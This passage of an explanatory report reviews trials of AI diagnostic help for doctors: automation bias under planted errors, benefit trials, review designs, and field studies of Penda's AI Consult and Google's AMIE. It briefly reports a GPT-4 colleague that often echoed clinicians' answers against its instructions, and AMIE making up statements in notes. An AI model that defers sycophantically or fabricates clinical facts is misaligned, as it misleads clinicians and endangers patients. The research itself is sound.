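*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test so far. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, as well as their usual reference works. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half got error-free recommendations.

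Three physicians scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group whose advice included planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

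These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the second group also had three cases with good advice. If its physicians did as well on those three as the first group did, they chose the correct diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, 29 points below the first group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Even so, the physicians seem to have reached the right answer in more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong.

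Every group in this trial used AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals also measured their accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own. The same review notes that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check, which is worrying for rare diseases, where checking is hardest.

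The trial used written cases and took place in one country, and half of the advice in the second group was wrong. A good system would be wrong less often, but it is hard to say how that would change the result. Physicians would have fewer chances to become suspicious, and a doctor who has seen fifty good suggestions in a row may barely look at the next one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues imitated this build-up of trust. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a category for each mammogram, and made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Categorizing a mammogram is quicker than working through a differential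 diagnosis, so doctors might defer less in a complex case. But the result makes it hard to argue that experience keeps doctors from being misled by wrong suggestions.

When a doctor agrees with an AI system's wrong diagnosis, the agreement is sometimes a coincidence, because a hard case can mislead both in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. So the doctors would have made many of the same mistakes without the assistant. The 17-point difference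 could be automation bias, but the study was small and the difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors in real clinics who had help from a chatbot with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid little attention to the chatbot.

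### Trials of the benefit

Trials without planted errors measure how much doctors gain from AI advice of its usual quality. The first well-known one, from late 2023, was *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the ChatGPT study that Rodman co-wrote. It gave 50 US physicians up to six unpublished cases and an hour to work on them. All could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so part of that gap may reflect skill at prompting.

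In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues then used the same cases and scoring with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model compared the two analyses and criticised every diagnosis. Clinicians who read the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on average, and 82% after they saw the model's opinion and revised their answers.

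When clinicians answered first and then consulted the model, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. The model also got some details wrong. In one case it labeled a temperature of 99.6 °F a fever, although that is below the usual threshold, and the clinician corrected the error.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult cases that included images. Participants without AI listed the correct diagnosis among their first three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The participants failed mainly by rejecting correct suggestions. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that were initially wrong when GPT-5 was right.

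Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, and conclude that such errors were rare. But about a quarter of the AI group's answers, or roughly 69, were correct at the start, so the figure seems to include all of the initially correct answers, even those where GPT-5 agreed. If GPT-5 was wrong on these as often as it was overall, the specialists got a bad suggestion on only about 16 of them. One loss in 16 is still a good result, but 16 cases are too few to show that specialists are hard to mislead.

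A report from September 2026 was less encouraging. It covered ALLIANCE, a trial in which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three published rheumatology cases. Half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified for sale in the European Union. Their first diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for physicians who used their normal resources, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Both groups started at about the same level and improved by about the same amount, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

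The physicians with Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 in the other group, which is a useful saving because they lost no accuracy. But their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. Confidence also outpaced accuracy in the other group, so the tool did not create the gap.

The other report concerned a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Its first version, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), pooled 15 studies and found that language models improved physicians' accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. An updated version with 42 studies gives 0.22, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.27, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). In a trial like Goh's, where the researchers expected a standard deviation of about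 16 points, that would be an improvement of three or four points. Results varied a lot between studies, most of which took place in simulated settings.

### What separates the results

| Trial | What doctors without AI could use | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | Usual resources | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | Usual resources | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
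| Bentegeac and colleagues, correct diagnosis in first three | No competing resources | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| ALLIANCE, from MedPage Today, correct diagnosis first | Usual resources | 35% | 33% | 33% |

The last column explains the ALLIANCE result. Prof. Valmed by itself was no more accurate than a physician with a search engine, so even a perfect judge of its advice would have gained little from it. ALLIANCE used only three cases, however, and the tool might have done better on a different set. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 did far better than the participants, so they could improve a great deal even though they ignored half of its useful corrections.

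A doctor who normally looks things up will gain less from AI than one who has nothing else to consult. Cusacovich and colleagues found that AI increased the share of cases in which the doctor's first three diagnoses included the right one by 12 percentage points, but the doctors working without it had no reference works.

Clinicians gained more in Everett's trial than in Goh's. A better model does not explain the difference, because the model alone performed about equally well in both trials, as did the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues credit the structured way of working, and they are probably right at least in part. But Goh's participants also had less experience with generative AI: only 16% used it at least weekly, compared with 39% of Everett's. Part of the gain in the group that answered first may also have come from taking a second look at the case.

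Training may help doctors benefit more from a model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians who had taken an AI course. Bentegeac and colleagues report its result as 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without, by far the largest gain of any trial here. The physicians in the planted-error trial had also taken a course, but bad advice still lowered their scores, so learning to use a model well apparently does not teach doctors to notice when it is wrong.

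Time spent on each case may be another factor. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), some of the researchers who later ran ALLIANCE found that students with a language model did better than both students with conventional resources and, unusually, the model alone. Roemer and colleagues report that the students with the model spent 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 seconds in the control group. The physicians in ALLIANCE, by contrast, used the AI to finish faster. Students and physicians differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but people who spend longer with a model's answer are plausibly better at separating its good ideas from its bad ones.

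The form of the advice also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiology advice helped physicians overall, but the accuracy gains from a plain answer (5.0 points) and a differential diagnosis (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

### Ways to organise the review

Doctors could write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This keeps the AI from influencing their first judgment and gives the hospital a record for counting how often doctors switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. In Everett's trial, diagnosing first took about a minute longer per case than reading the AI's answer first, though the difference was not statistically significant.

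In the same trial, clinicians who read the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16), although overall scores did not differ significantly. The AI was usually right on these cases, so a clinician who deferred to it would have done well. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately include errors in the AI's opinions, and if they had, reading the AI first might have been the worse choice.

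When the model gives a second opinion, the risk is instead that it defers to the doctor, which makes its agreement weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. In Everett's trial, clinicians who answered before consulting the model then pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model often followed them despite its instructions. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had worked independently.

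An easy fix is for the software to run the model on the case alone, store the result and reveal it only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. The model would then see the doctor's answer and compare the two. This would remove the most obvious source of false agreement, but it would not help if the doctor's suspicion is already in the case notes.

A system can also run in the background and alert clinicians only when it detects a possible mistake in their decisions, as one tool in Kenyan clinics does. This saves their attention for the cases that need it. But clinicians may start to treat the absence of an alert as approval, or get so many alerts that they stop reading them.

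A related design warns the doctor about the AI's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models from different families. According to the trial's abstract, the physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

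That is a useful gain for little effort, but planted errors are probably the easiest kind for other models to spot, because those models have no particular reason to share mistakes that researchers inserted. When a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because little has been written about a disease, models from other companies may well make the same one and show a green light. The next test should use errors that ChatGPT made by itself.

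In the strictest design, no diagnosis or personal medical advice reaches the patient until a physician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. This "guardrailed" AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat but must not give a diagnosis or any personal medical advice. A second AI agent checks each message before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

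A primary care physician reviews the full transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen. The physician can edit the note and the message, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. This meets several of the conditions for a real review, since the physician can read the original conversation and refuse to approve the message. The review also took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

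The physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits improved the diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. AMIE's notes did contain errors, including one in which it overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely than it should have. Vedadi and colleagues report that physicians consistently corrected statements AMIE had made up, so the reviewers seem to have been much better at finding factual mistakes than at improving the diagnosis.

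Physician review may still be useful despite this result. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, which left little to improve. The reviewers and the independent raters may have wanted different things from a note, and many edits only shortened the notes. The reviewers could not contact patients directly, and some said in interviews that they wanted to. They found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were so long. Nobody planted serious errors, so the study doesn't show how many the physicians would have caught. A later study used AMIE in a real clinic.

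### Should doctors ask for a diagnosis at all?

Gurpreet Dhaliwal, the expert who discussed Case 28-2025 alongside CaBot, thinks that asking AI to solve a case means "starting with the end". He would prefer doctors to use it for "wayfinding", or finding their way through the case. The AI might point out a trend in the patient's course, suggest a helpful blood test, cite a recent study or find a laboratory result in a decades-old record, but the doctor would still put the diagnosis together.

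Wayfinding makes the AI's output easier to check. A doctor can verify a claim that a patient was anaemic in 1998 by opening the record. Checking a diagnosis of sarcoidosis is much harder, and the doctor may have asked for help because they couldn't work it out. Wayfinding would also preserve more of the doctor's own practice in diagnosis. However, a doctor can't easily see what the AI failed to point out in a long record.

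One reply is that AI adds the most as a second opinion. A patient whose doctors have run out of ideas needs a new one, which a list of trends may not provide. Rodman has argued for using AI as a second check. The trials give this view some support. In Everett's trial, the AI improved the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to the patient, mainly by preventing very poor answers.

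No trial has compared wayfinding, in which the system helps the doctor find the next piece of evidence, with a second opinion, in which it suggests diagnoses. A doctor could use both at different times. Early in a case, when the information is incomplete, wayfinding seems safer than a confident diagnosis. Once the usual tests have failed to explain the illness, a list of possible diagnoses is more valuable, and the doctor knows enough about the case to judge it.

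### What review does to 1,000 diagnoses

The number of wrong diagnoses depends greatly on the doctors who review the system's suggestions. Suppose an AI system gives one diagnosis to each of 1,000 patients and gets 200 wrong. If doctors correct half of these errors, 100 remain. But doctors also reject correct suggestions. If they replace 5% of the 800 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, that adds 40 errors, for a total of 140.

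The table assumes throughout that doctors catch half of the errors. The other figures are also assumptions, chosen for illustration.

| AI error rate | Correct diagnoses that doctors drop | Wrong without review | Errors missed | Correct diagnoses dropped | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 5% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 20% | 15% | 200 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
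| 10% | 5% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 4% | 5% | 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 |

In general, review reduces the number of wrong diagnoses only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × drop rate.

If a system misdiagnoses 20% of cases and doctors catch half of those errors, they can reject up to 12.5% of the correct diagnoses before their review does more harm than good. If the system misdiagnoses only 4% of cases and doctors still catch half of the errors, the limit is about 2%. A doctor who improves the results of a mediocre system can therefore worsen those of a very good one, even while catching errors and rejecting correct diagnoses at the same rates.

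Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors made this argument in *JAMA* in August 2026. As Medical Economics reports, they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to work without a doctor in some areas of medicine by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest in this. One runs a company that offers AI-based care, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

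The argument's arithmetic is sound, and the nephrology trial fits it, but the calculation counts every wrong diagnosis equally. A doctor who misses half of the errors but catches nearly all of the dangerous ones may be worth having even if total errors rise. As Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge, most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In these, the AI and the doctor usually have the same written information, so the doctor can't add anything by examining the patient or asking another question.

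Most hospitals currently have doctors working without AI, so the relevant comparison for them is with those doctors rather than with unreviewed AI. If the doctors alone would misdiagnose 250 of the 1,000 patients, every row of the table is an improvement, including the one with 220 errors.

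## What happened when such systems were tested in real clinics?

In a randomized trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, clinicians who had an AI tool checking their work wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients did not have measurably better outcomes. The tool, Penda Health's AI Consult, comments on a clinician's notes during the visit. Google's AMIE, which researchers have tried in a Boston clinic, interviews patients by text before they see a doctor. Both tools are similar to the AI discussant, but neither argues a case the way CaBot does, and the patients in both studies mostly had everyday complaints.

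The accuracy figures from these studies therefore provide little evidence about CaBot. The studies also showed how clinicians treat a language model's advice when a real patient is waiting, and how hard it is to show that better diagnosis makes patients healthier. Those findings probably do apply to CaBot, because they depend more on clinics than on the design of the tool.

### A second reader in Nairobi

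Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi that together handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus a supervised internship and often has no senior doctor to ask.

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version starts by itself whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines, and shows the result as a traffic light:

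- Green is a tick, meaning that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a possible safety problem, which the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

The clinician can overrule any of these. The advice arrives in under three seconds on average, and Penda considered this speed more important than the better reasoning of slower models. If the advice comes after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient, it is awkward to take the plan back. CaBot needed six minutes to prepare its Löfgren talk, almost half the length of a typical visit at Penda.

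*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

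The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, which implies that the error rate fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. Both rates are high partly because the physicians also judged whether the clinician had recorded relevant additional conditions, such as anaemia in a patient who came about a cough.

The physicians saw only the notes, which weakens this result. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a clinician who listened to a patient's chest but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did both. Better record-keeping could therefore explain part of the improvement, particularly the 32% drop in history-taking errors. It is less likely to explain the drop in wrong prescriptions.

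The software had little effect until Penda's managers got involved. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its alerts. Diagnostic errors fell by only 6% that month, with an interval that included no effect. Penda then appointed coaches and sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved alerts alongside their colleagues' rates, and the rate fell to 20%. A clinic that installs such a tool without this follow-up should probably expect a reduction in diagnostic errors closer to 6% than to 16%.

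Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while the rate in the other group stayed about the same. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning from the alerts, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill seen in the Polish colonoscopy study. The clinicians may also have learned what kind of notes avoid a red alert.

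There was a cost in time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Penda's safety reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm, but they did find cases where the tool failed to prevent harm. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but the alerts did not always display then, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

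OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and employs several of the authors. These ties were a good reason to run a more independent trial with better patient follow-up, though they don't make the results wrong.

### The randomized trial

That trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers and randomly gave 52 of the officers access to AI Consult. The other 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off.

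The researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who had read the tool's advice on one patient could not forget it when treating the next. In such a cluster-randomized trial, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues therefore assumed they would need 1.5 times as many patients as a trial that randomized patients individually.

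The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

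Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the group without AI (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics whose patients differ. The table uses invented numbers for two clinics.

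| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics together | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 23 of 1,200 (1.9%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of the AI patients went to the clinic with sicker patients. Adjusting for clinic accounts for this by comparing patients at the same clinic.

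The real trial had large imbalances of this kind. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Kawangware were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, is therefore probably fairer. But it relies on a statistical model at clinics with so few patients in one group, because at a failure rate of 2%, the expected number of failures among 24 patients is only about 0.5.

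Neither figure shows a benefit. The raw count has eight more failures with AI. The adjusted interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, or in absolute terms from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm. If the tool had no effect, an adjusted difference at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

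Slightly more patients had treatment failures in the AI group than in the comparison group, but news coverage made the result sound better. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. A reader would assume from this that fewer patients in the AI group had failures.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the tool either. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, around 14 times as many as this one enrolled.

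The comparison group may also have performed better than usual. Its officers worked alongside colleagues who had the tool and could pick up their habits. Many had probably used AI Consult in the study that ended four days earlier at nearly all the same clinics. If clinicians learn from the alerts, as Korom and colleagues believe, both groups would have gained some of the benefit, and the comparison would have understated the tool's effect.

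The clearest improvement was in the notes. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI (1.28 to 2.36). The figures were similar for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits seen in the first study did not recur.

On more specific checks, officers with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, diagnose high blood pressure or recognise malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Still, if none of these common decisions improved, it is odd that the panel preferred the diagnoses and plans overall. The tool may again have improved the writing more than the care.

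The tool's use of GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, apparently because officers chose cheaper ones. The researchers did this calculation after seeing the results, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The trial also measured how clinicians respond to advice in ordinary practice, where the advice contains no planted errors and they are free to ignore it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category, and was neutral about the rest.

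Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

In most of these unjustified decisions, the officer must have failed to fully follow advice that the panel considered safe. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, and so were the decisions on all 82 alerts that the panel did not rate as safe, at least 439 such cases would remain. Automation bias, the danger in the planted-error trials, therefore can't have been the main problem here. The pattern is closer to that of the nephrology trial, in which specialists rejected about half of the model's useful corrections.

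Some of the officers may have had reasons that the panel could not see in the record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. They may also have been tired of the alerts. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told NPR that its recommendations help her about half the time and that the rest are less useful but seldom wrong. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, a pace that gives officers good reason to skim the alerts.

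If Penda used the tool for all of its 1,000 or so daily visits, and 35% of them produced a red alert, as at the end of the first study, the 4.2% rate would mean around 15 unsafe or inappropriate red alerts a day. Officers would need to reject those while accepting far more of the good ones than they do now. Managers who push clinicians to clear every red alert, as Penda's coaching did to some extent, could increase both the benefit and the risk.

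### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In earlier tests of AMIE, actors played the patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reports on 100 real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about the problem, suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to raise with the doctor, and wrote a summary. The doctor received the summary and the full conversation.

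A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the chat, might come to clinical harm because of it, or asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations met any of these conditions. The physicians stepped in with comments three times, including once to correct AMIE when it said the date of a patient's past operation was in the future, and once to explain when a patient should seek emergency care.

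Zero stops is encouraging for a system that suggests diagnoses directly to patients, although a problem that arises once in several hundred conversations would probably not have appeared. The study also excluded the patients for whom a mistake might be most dangerous. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers left out pregnant patients and anyone who came about their mental health. Participants had to use a computer rather than a phone, were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and knew that a doctor was watching.

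To measure accuracy, three internists read each patient's record eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98 cases. AMIE's first choice was correct or very close in 55 cases (56%), its first three choices included the diagnosis in 73 (about 75%), and its full list of up to seven included it in 88 (90%).

These figures may be somewhat too high, because the standard was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment and no test had confirmed it. The doctor who saw the patient had usually received AMIE's list beforehand and may have been influenced by it. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases than in the ones a test had confirmed, but the difference was not significant, and the unconfirmed cases may have been easier.

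Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without telling them which were which. There was no significant difference in the quality of the lists of diagnoses, or in whether the plans were safe and appropriate. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective.

The doctors had one advantage over AMIE, which could not examine the patient or look up the medical record. They could do both, and could also read AMIE's conversation. Without an examination, it makes sense to keep more possibilities open and to order more tests. But there are signs that language models order too much in other settings too. Cheng (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as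 much as the physicians' choices. CaBot's lymph node biopsy in the Löfgren case would fit this pattern.

AMIE stored its plans only for the research, and no doctor or patient saw them. The study shows that AMIE could write plans about as safe as a doctor's, but because no one acted on them, it could not test what would happen if someone did. It also had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE made anyone better off.

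In 44 surveys from doctors who had read the summary, 75% said it helped them prepare for the visit, and 57% said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In another 16 surveys, the doctors said they had not had a chance to read it. A summary emailed outside the time a doctor sets aside for preparation is easy to miss.

AMIE keeps a working list of diagnoses with a probability for each. Its confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was approaching the right diagnosis, a finding that bears directly on CaBot's confident narration. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues conclude that showing doctors the reasoning of a system like AMIE is unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

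Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study. Rodman, a senior author, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of it.

### Real patients' records, but no effect on their care

Researchers can also test a model on real patients' records without letting its answers affect care. The emergency study in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians did this. Its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports results for 79 patients at Beth Israel. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the records available at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists, and for most lists they could not tell whether a person or a model had written them.

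| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| At admission to a ward or intensive care | 80% | 76% | 68% |

o1's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, it was ahead of the better physician by only three patients out of 79. The staged conferences in CPC-Bench would suggest the opposite pattern, since much of o3's advantage over an older model there came from information that other people had gathered. One possible reason for the difference is that a triage note on a common emergency contains more useful clues than the opening lines of a case chosen for its difficulty.

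The version in *Science* covers 76 patients, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*. Judging by Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*, the widely quoted figures of 67% for the model and 55% for physicians seem to come only from the early stage, where the model's lead was widest.

Rodman, also a senior author of this study, told NPR that his main conclusion is that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", as Smithsonian Magazine reports. The results support him for diagnosis from written records. But the physicians in the comparison also had only the records, whereas the doctors in the emergency room could see how ill the patient looked. The paper describes the emergency test as a proof of concept because doctors there often have to decide how urgent a case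 is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, and they can make those decisions well without knowing the diagnosis.

Of these studies, this one is the most closely related to CaBot, since Manrai, Buckley and Rodman worked on both and o1 preceded the o3 model that CaBot used. Its results suggest that CaBot's performance on conference cases is not just due to their tidy write-ups.

Results were less favourable at a lung clinic in Turkey. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose systems a standard form and any chest X-rays for each of 120 outpatients, and asked for one diagnosis per patient. The reference diagnosis was the one that at least two of three lung specialists had reached from the same material. ChatGPT-5.2's diagnosis matched the reference in 65% of cases, Microsoft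 Copilot's in 63% and Gemini 3 Flash's in 48%. The examining doctor's diagnosis matched it in 91%.

The models had the same information as the three specialists, so missing information can't explain the gap. The format explains some of it, because a system allowed only one answer gets no credit for a good second choice. AMIE's first choice was right only 56% of the time, even though its list usually contained the diagnosis. Several of the study's categories also overlap in practice. For example, diagnosing acute bronchitis instead of a lingering cough after an infection might not change the treatment much.

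Other disagreements would matter more. The specialists diagnosed pneumonia in four patients and ChatGPT in 11, so at least seven people might have received antibiotics for pneumonia that the specialists did not think they had. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed all three cases of lung cancer, and the paper's tables contradict each other on whether Gemini caught one. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often these systems miss cancer, but they show that a respectable overall score can hide the mistakes patients would care about most. More than a third of the patients had asthma, so results on asthma dominate the total.

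### Why better decisions may not make patients healthier

The Kenyan studies found improvements in process measures, which record what clinicians do, such as whether they write down the right diagnosis or order the right test. They found no clear change in outcome measures, which record what happens to the patient. Mateen called the trial's result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

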